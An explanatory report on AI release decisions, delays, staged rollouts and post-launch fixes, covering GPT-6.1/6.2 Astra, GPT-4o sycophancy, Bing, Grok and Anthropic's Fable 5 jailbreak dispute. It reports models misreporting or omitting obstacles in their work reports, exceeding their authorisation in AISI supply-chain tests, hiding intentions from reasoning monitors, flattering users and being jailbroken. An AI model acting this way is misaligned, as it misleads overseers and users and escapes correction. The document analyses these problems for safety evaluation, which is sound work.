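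The decision probably cost OpenAI some business. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) mentions users who promised to switch to Anthropic's models. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra arrived, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a general index and cost less, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026).

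### How GPT-6.2 Astra compares

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it called off GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.1 had come out on schedule, users would have had a new Astra two and a half to seven weeks sooner.

In the passages of the GPT-6.2 system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that measure how models carry out tasks on their own. But both were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, and Mowshowitz says this partly mitigated the problem.

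| | GPT-6 Astra (released in September) | GPT-6.1 Astra (held back) | GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within its authorisation | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests | Worse than GPT-6 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests |
| Reporting its work | More honest than GPT-6.1 Astra | Inaccurate about what it had and hadn't done | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles |
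| Resisting jailbreaks | Refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity test | No published result | Regressions, which OpenAI partly mitigated |

Omitting an obstacle is similar to the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, but not identical. If a user asks a model to run ten checks on a program and it can run only eight, the model misreports its actions by claiming to have run all ten, whereas it omits an obstacle by saying that eight passed without mentioning the other two. In both cases, the user is likely to trust the program more than the evidence justifies.

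Brevity may be one cause of the omissions. OpenAI designed the new models to do more with fewer output tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes, and a shorter report has less room for bad news. This is a guess, which OpenAI could test by asking the model for longer reports and counting the omissions again.

The fault matters more in GPT-6.2 Astra because it is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. One danger OpenAI lists is that such a model could give researchers misleading accounts of experiments and so undermine safety work on later models. A researcher who isn't told about a failed check could be misled in the same way, even without any intent to deceive.

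The jailbreak regression is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in a test where GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be somewhat worse than its predecessor and still much better than models from earlier in the year. OpenAI also restricted who could use the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, which limits the damage if the model is easier to trick.

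GPT-6.2 Astra also gives some reason for optimism about the trade-off Jain described. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks with many steps, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points, and each task cost less than a third as much. If its results on staying within scope also held steady, a model can get better at finishing tasks without overstepping its authority more often.

### Whether the wait worked

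The published results suggest that the wait helped with one of the two faults. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorisation, while GPT-6.2 Astra was about as good as GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI probably reversed that decline. Both later models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some aspect of reporting. Outsiders cannot tell which of the two was worse at reporting, because OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's results.

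Those results could change the verdict. In a hypothetical case, GPT-6 Astra leaves something important out of 4% of its reports and GPT-6.2 Astra does so in 6%. If the figure for GPT-6.1 Astra were 20%, the wait would have removed most of the problem. If it were also 6%, the wait would have achieved nothing on this point, and OpenAI would have released a model in November with the same fault that stopped the release in September.

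For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to run all three models through the same tests, with the same reasoning settings and safeguards. Comparing scores across successive system cards isn't enough, because OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests in September, and a model could appear to improve or decline only because the test had changed. OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's card with that model's results on the updated tests.

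Matching GPT-6 Astra is also a modest achievement. On the day OpenAI called off the GPT-6.1 release, UK AISI published its own results from testing GPT-6 Astra in simulated supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. The model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have suspected a simulation. Still, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its scope in the company's own tests.

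GPT-6.2 Astra was more aware of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at hiding its intentions from systems that monitor its reasoning. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it was in September. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the problems harder.

Even complete results for all three models wouldn't isolate the effect of waiting, because OpenAI changed the model's abilities as well as its faults. The best evidence would come from comparing two checkpoints of GPT-6.1 Astra, one from before the repair work and one from after, with as little other training as possible in between.

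### Waiting for better safeguards

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were in how the model itself behaved. In other cases, a developer has delayed a model because the protections around it were not ready.

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections against cyberattacks, both by malicious users and by the model itself. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its authority. In one new test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model proposed, and the model never tried to get around the decision.

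These improvements have drawbacks for users. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems, and it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group at first.

This comparison also leaves out the most useful figure, GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate before the delay. OpenAI instead compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, so some of the rise in refusals from 59% to 91.5% may have come from training that OpenAI would have done on the original schedule. But this case is better evidence than GPT-6.1 Astra that a delay led to practical safety work, because OpenAI describes what it added during those weeks.

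Anthropic's pause is broader. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The word "general" leaves room for a limited release, such as the one Anthropic had earlier arranged for Claude Mythos. He also announced a separate delay to the training of the next model.

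The pause ends when the filters have improved enough, not after a set time. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed waiting period, which can end with nothing improved. But much of the condition's value depends on how much improvement Anthropic requires. Anthropic could make the condition easy to check by naming a test, the score the filters must reach, and the outsider who will run it.

Better filters would not have been enough for GPT-6.1 Astra. A filter can block a request for help with a weapon, and a monitor can stop an unauthorised action, but neither can easily detect that a model has left something out of a report. To do that, a monitor has to follow the whole task and compare the report with what happened. Correcting this kind of fault takes more training, and the developer then has to repeat its tests on the new model.

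### The open-weight model that OpenAI delayed twice

OpenAI had little choice but to finish its checks before releasing its open-weight model in 2025. It had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and it originally planned to release this one in early summer.

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model twice, but only the second delay was about safety. In June, Sam Altman said that the researchers had done something unexpected and impressive and needed more time. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", and gave no new date.

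The most important test measured how dangerous someone else could make the model. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and remove its refusals, so the original's behavior is a poor guide to the risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers, led by Eric Wallace, acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it web browsing and practice on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges.

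Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" level in both areas. It was only slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggested changes. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

The extra time seems mainly to have made OpenAI more confident that the release was acceptable. The published results don't describe a dangerous ability that the company found in July and removed by August, and they don't separate the tests it ran after the postponement from those it had already run. This was still a sensible use of three weeks, because OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model if the attack tests had come out badly after the weights were public.

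The result also depends on what others have already released. Publishing a model that adds little to the dangers of existing open-weight models may be reasonable, but if every developer follows this rule, the total danger can rise in small steps. The researchers could also test only the attacks they knew about in 2025, while the weights will be available to people who know better ones.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

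The decisions above were each about a particular model. A developer can also promise in advance to stop if it can't meet its own standard. This is useful because the developer commits before it knows how much it would lose by pausing.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The third version, in February 2026, removed this commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to bind the company unilaterally while its competitors were racing ahead. The new policy argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

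Under the new policy, the company would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is a much weaker promise, because it allows a company in second place to continue development however dangerous its models are.

Kaplan's argument fits the race between developers described earlier, in which each firm would gain if both waited but neither can rely on the other to do so. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. The promise was also most valuable in the situation that led Anthropic to drop it, because a company with no rivals hardly needs a commitment not to race.

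Nine months later, Anthropic paused general releases anyway. By then, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Altman had endorsed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, CBS News reported. A developer loses less by pausing when its rivals are also being careful. Anthropic's behavior in 2026 is therefore some evidence that a developer may wait without having promised to, but it doesn't show what the company would do if its competitors sped up again.

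### OpenAI's safety cases and stage reviews

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI introduced rules that require staff to justify each step towards release. One rule requires a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did.

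A safety case starts from a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, the main claim might be that the model will not do serious harm by exceeding its authority. To support it, the developer could argue that the model rarely exceeds its authority in realistic tests, that a monitor catches most of the exceptions, and that staff can stop the model before the rest cause serious damage. If the model often acts without permission in the tests, the first part of the argument fails, and the developer has to improve the model or show that the monitor alone is good enough.

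A safety case has an advantage over a list of test scores because the developer has to explain why good scores mean that the model is safe. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that the model recognised the tests. However, the developer still chooses which dangers the argument covers. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists the company's initial guidelines for safety cases about training, which cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of model misbehaviour.

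OpenAI reviews models in stages and relies on different protections at each. During training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. As more people use the model, the model's own good behavior and the controls around it matter more. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period when only some employees have access.

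If an early review shows that a model exceeds its authority, staff can retrain it with little embarrassment because no one has announced a launch yet. OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra at most about a month before the planned release, when a delay was bound to attract attention.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the new requirements slow down its releases. It says only that the decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves some discretion about who checks the result.

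### When a company judges its own model

Under all these rules, the company that sets the bar for release also decides whether a model has met it, so it can always let the model pass. Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves credit for making the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but calls it negligent to rely on a private company for such decisions. Having the best model on the market is very profitable. OpenAI has also repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and its competitors may be less cautious. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

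OpenAI's written rules partly support this argument. Its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk does not increase.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work to users less honestly than GPT-6 Astra did. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its work. There may be a good explanation. False claims about completed work could be more serious than omitted obstacles, or GPT-6.1 Astra may have done much worse than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only slightly worse. But OpenAI has not published the level of honesty it requires, so outsiders can't tell whether it held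 GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard or a lower one.

OpenAI failed its own model and gave up a planned launch the day before its developer conference. It would have had no reason to do this if its standard were only for show. Jackson doubts that it was a publicity stunt to make the technology seem powerful, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. So a company can enforce its own standard even when doing so hurts the company, but one case can't show how often it will, or whether it would if the harm to the company were much greater.

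A better reply would be to let outsiders check the company's reasoning. OpenAI says that the evaluators who began working inside the company in November will complement its safety cases. Apollo, for example, is studying whether models work against their developers, which tests a claim that a safety case might rely on. Mowshowitz notes that if OpenAI asks Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. The first assessments can expose a weak argument, but they concern training and internal use, and Apollo has no power to block a release.

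OpenAI could answer much of the objection without waiting for a regulator by publishing the required scores before it tests a model and the results for every model it finishes, including those it holds back. The company could still choose an easy standard, but people would notice if it lowered the standard for the next version.

### Estimating the harm a delay prevented

No one can count the people protected by delaying a model, because the incidents the delay may have prevented never happened. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, the model might have deleted files without permission in thousands of companies, or OpenAI's monitor might have stopped nearly every attempt. The benefits that users missed during the wait are almost as hard to measure.

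While GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed, users kept using GPT-6 Astra and its competitors, which had faults of their own. The harm prevented by the delay is therefore the harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused minus the harm those models caused in the same weeks. The difference could have been negative if the delay had led users to switch to a less careful developer's model.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. People learn that a developer held back a model only when the developer announces the decision or somebody leaks it. A company that spends another month on repairs may leave no public record, and neither may one that sees a bad test result and launches anyway. Well-publicised decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra therefore don't show how often safety tests change a launch.

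A developer could still estimate part of the missing figure. OpenAI already simulates how a new model would handle tasks that people gave to earlier ones, and could do the same with a model it has decided not to release. In its simulation of internal coding work, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved seriously about 6.3 times in 10,000 tasks. If GPT-6.1 Astra had twice that rate, holding it back would prevent roughly 630 serious cases for every million similar tasks that GPT-6 Astra handled in its place. The estimate would depend on how well the simulation matched real use and would miss rare disasters, but OpenAI could use it to weigh the benefits of a delay against its drawbacks.

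## Faults found after launch and repaired in later versions

A faulty release leaves more evidence than a version that was held back, including who found the fault, how long the repair took and sometimes who was hurt. Such cases support the argument for learning from use only if competent testing before launch would have missed the faults and later versions don't repeat them.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

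In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

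The fault came from the way OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses using several reward signals, and it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

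OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and its standard behavior tests generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers who talked with the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it released the update.

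The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the fault and another two to remove it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

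The quick repair supports learning from public use, but the fault itself is better evidence for testing before release. OpenAI knew about this kind of failure and could have tested for it. One simple test is to ask the model the same question twice, as users with opposite opinions, and see whether its answer changes to suit them. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

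A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI was measuring how much people liked the model, and the fault was that it had become too eager to please. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, each extra user makes a trial more likely to reveal the harm, but here users' ratings favored the faulty version. The full release revealed the problem because people read whole conversations and complained about them publicly. A small trial might have done the same if OpenAI had asked for written comments. It later proposed an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

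OpenAI also changed its criteria for blocking a launch. Previously, the tests that could block one had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company had used its measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It now promised to consider blocking a launch over deception, reliability or personality, even if testers' judgement was the only evidence. OpenAI's decision 17 months later to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model misreported its work, is consistent with that promise. If the GPT-4o episode contributed to that decision, it had benefits well beyond the repair of one update.

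There is also some evidence that the repair lasted. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. This is a large improvement, but a test of single replies doesn't measure how months of daily conversation with a model affect someone.

### Earlier and later failures: Bing and Grok

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of users. Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. On 16 February, the New York Times published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

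Microsoft found that long conversations could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, and a few days later it began to relax the limits. The repair worked quickly because Microsoft only had to block long conversations, not retrain the model, but this also took away a feature that many users enjoyed.

Microsoft said it hadn't fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for entertainment, so it did learn something about its product from public use. But a tester could have held a two-hour conversation in an afternoon, so practical testing might have found the fault before launch.

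Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a less encouraging case. It replies publicly to posts on the social network X, and on 8 July 2025 it wrote antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. Users noticed immediately, and xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. The company later apologised. It said a change to the code around the model, active for 16 hours, had made Grok repeat extremist views from users' posts, and it removed that code.

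Only two months earlier, Grok had brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised stricter reviews of such changes and a round-the-clock monitoring team. The July fault was different, but xAI had not fixed its process well enough to stop another change to the software around the model from reaching the public without adequate checks.

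Small changes are a particular problem for iterative deployment because a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and may not repeat the tests it would run on a new model. OpenAI updated GPT-4o without an announcement because it expected the effects to be subtle, and concluded afterwards that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

### Claude Fable 5 and the US government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

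In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably be found.

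Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of this, it asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and Anthropic resisted, according to Politico reporting cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

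The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. On the evidence in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

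The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* sets out the case for the government, which starts from Anthropic's own view that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release. If Fable 5 has the same abilities and its safeguards are easy to bypass, it could be a similar threat to national security. This argument would be strong if the jailbreak were universal and weaker if it were narrow, but on 12 June officials had little time to establish which kind it was.

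On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, after about 19 days offline.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to commit staff and computing power to joint testing. Anthropic says researchers at US CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. Outsiders may not be able to read those results because, according to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing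 its evaluations.

Nobody has reported an attack that used this jailbreak, so the repair apparently came before any harm. The jailbreak was discovered despite thousands of hours of testing, which supports the case for learning from use. But Anthropic had deliberately accepted that some narrow jailbreaks would remain, so the episode was largely a dispute about how safe the model had to be before release. More testing would not have settled how much risk the government was willing to accept.

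To make such disputes easier to resolve, Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon finding would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would help developers decide whether to withdraw a model before repairing a fault. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell access to its models, so governments may want to set their own thresholds.

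### Starting strict and relaxing later

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 had already been stricter than Anthropic wanted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and would reduce false alarms as it learned from use.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should notice the difference most. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets users ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them, so the figure doesn't show that the classifier became 60% better at telling good requests from bad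 ones.

Starting with strict safeguards is probably the best way for a developer to use what it learns after release, because more of its mistakes will then be ones it can safely correct later.

Learning from use also requires records of what users do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so staff could study jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that this hurt its relationships with customers. For Fable 5.1, it is introducing a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, so Anthropic has less material for investigating an attack on those accounts.

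### Whether safeguards improve from version to version

Single cases can't show whether later versions are generally safer. The most useful measurements come from UK AISI, whose staff pose as attackers and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer harmful biology questions reliably and more than seven hours to do the same with the second, about 40 times as long.

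This is a substantial improvement, and a novice would need far longer than an expert. But seven hours is only one working day, and AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The report doesn't name the two systems or say that one replaced the other, so they may come from different companies. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found much less progress elsewhere, and some recent systems still failed against basic attacks that anyone could find.

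AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its robustness to attacks. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The effort a developer put into its defences seemed to matter much more, so a new version isn't safer just because it is newer or more capable.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the search for jailbreaks, a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to defeat may offer less protection than that figure suggests.

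Developers' own comparisons show improvements and regressions in the same release. The entries for GPT-6 Astra below come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and the others come from the system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Sonnet 5.

| New version | Compared with | Better | Worse or unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Resists jailbreaks and hidden instructions in web pages or files; refuses fewer harmless requests | Less likely to reveal misbehavior in its written reasoning, so harder to monitor |
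| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 and other recent Claude models | Rarely refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Somewhat more bad answers to single harmful requests; about the same in longer conversations |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Some improvement over earlier models | About the same overall |

GPT-6.2 Astra's weaker resistance to jailbreaks is another regression. Faults can return because a developer trains each version for many purposes, and training that makes a model more helpful or persistent can undo earlier safety work. Some regressions are easy to reduce. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests on Anthropic's own website, but businesses that build the model into their own products may use different instructions.

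OpenAI guards against old faults with regression testing, which checks each new version against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier ones. This is the clearest way that one version's failures can protect the next version's users. But it covers only failures the company has recorded, so a model can pass every old test and still be vulnerable to an attack nobody has tried. OpenAI therefore also ran new rounds of automated attacks on GPT-6 Astra.

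### What a later version cannot repair

Repairing a fault after launch does not undo the harm it has already caused. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety testing. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Raine to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Users and families filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025.

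State governments have since sued OpenAI too, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight other states in October, Tech Policy Press reported. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The courts would have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the harm.

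Adam Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The rollback returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model at issue in his family's suit. If the allegations are true, GPT-4o had a more serious fault than the one OpenAI found and removed in four days.

The difference may be that the flattery was more visible. It was absurd enough to be funny, and thousands of people posted examples. A conversation that slowly makes a vulnerable person worse happens in private, over weeks or months, and the person may rate every reply highly. OpenAI admitted that in training the April update it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's relationship with ChatGPT develops over time. People discover this kind of harm slowly, sometimes only when a family reads the conversations after a death. OpenAI introduced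 parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine family sued.

A developer cannot repair the copies of an open-weight model that other people hold, but before release it can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight biology models, but that further training could sometimes restore what the developer had left out.

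Open-weight models also limit how long a repair to a closed model stays useful. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Better safeguards on a closed model can therefore delay attackers for several months, giving defenders time to fix their systems. After that, attackers may be able to get the same help from an open-weight model with no working safeguards.

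Even when a developer can replace a version for everyone, users may object. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many people protested, including some who regarded GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so some of the people most attached to the old model were choosing the one more likely to tell them what they wanted to hear.

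OpenAI then tried to make the old model safer without withdrawing it. From September 2025, it passed some emotionally sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a newer model, and users who wanted to choose the model themselves complained again. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after it first tried to.

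## What staged releases have found and prevented

A fault in a model does less damage if somebody notices it while few people have the model. This is one reason to stage a release, which a developer can do in two ways.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing smaller models before larger ones. Most leading developers now run their best models on their own computers. They stage releases instead by giving the full model to a few organisations first, or by giving it to everyone with its most dangerous abilities switched off.

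A developer that releases a smaller model first may miss problems with the final product, which may have abilities the smaller model lacks. Releasing the final model to a few chosen users first avoids this, but those users may not use it as the public will.

### How a stage could help

A stage can make a release safer in several ways:

- The first users may find faults that the developer can repair before more people get the model.
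- Fewer people meet a fault before the repair. If a fault harms one conversation in 10,000 and takes four days to fix, it does harm 400 times at 1 million conversations a day and 40,000 times at 100 million.
- Defenders get a head start. If a model is good at finding security flaws, software makers can use it to find and fix their own before attackers have anything similar.
- The developer learns what the next step should be, such as which safeguards to add or whom to admit.

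Limiting the number of users helps even if the developer learns nothing, but then it mostly delays the harm, because the fault is still there when everyone gets the model. A head start helps even if the model has no faults, because the danger it addresses comes from people using a model that works well.

### How many conversations it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault occurs at random in a share *p* of conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

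1 − (1 − p)^n

If a rare fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, a developer needs about 3/*p* conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, that is about 30,000 conversations.

| How often the fault occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 30,000 conversations | Cases per day at 100 million conversations |
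|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3% | 100 |

A stage of 30,000 conversations would very probably miss a one-in-a-million fault, which would then occur about 100 times a day after a full release. The stage could also miss more common faults. If nothing goes wrong in 30,000 conversations, the developer can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to 10,000 cases a day at full scale.

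A thousand users who each have ten conversations a day would need three days to reach 30,000 conversations and 300 days to reach 3 million. The public, at 100 million conversations a day, would reach 3 million in about 43 minutes. This difference is a good argument for learning about rare, mild faults from public use, and for finding faults that could kill someone some other way.

The calculation also assumes somebody notices the fault whenever it occurs. If users and monitoring systems catch only one case in ten, the developer needs ten times as many conversations. Some faults are easy to miss, such as a failed check that the model leaves out of its report.

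### Why the first users may be a poor guide

The formula assumes that the first users' conversations are representative of everyone's, and often they aren't. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its conversations with people in a mental health crisis, and one in every 1,000 conversations is with someone in such a crisis. The public would encounter the fault 1,000 times a day. But if the first users are all banks and security companies, they might never encounter it, however long the stage lasts.

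Organisations chosen for early access mostly use the model for work. They often employ people who can check its answers, and they know they could lose access if they misuse it. The developer also tries to exclude the people most likely to attack the safeguards, so a first stage with few problems reveals little about how well the safeguards will withstand attacks after wider release.

A random sample of ordinary users would be more representative, but it could include someone with bad intentions. It can also miss a fault because users like it, as happened in OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

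### GPT-2's four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model wrote coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It had built the model in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest that year: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

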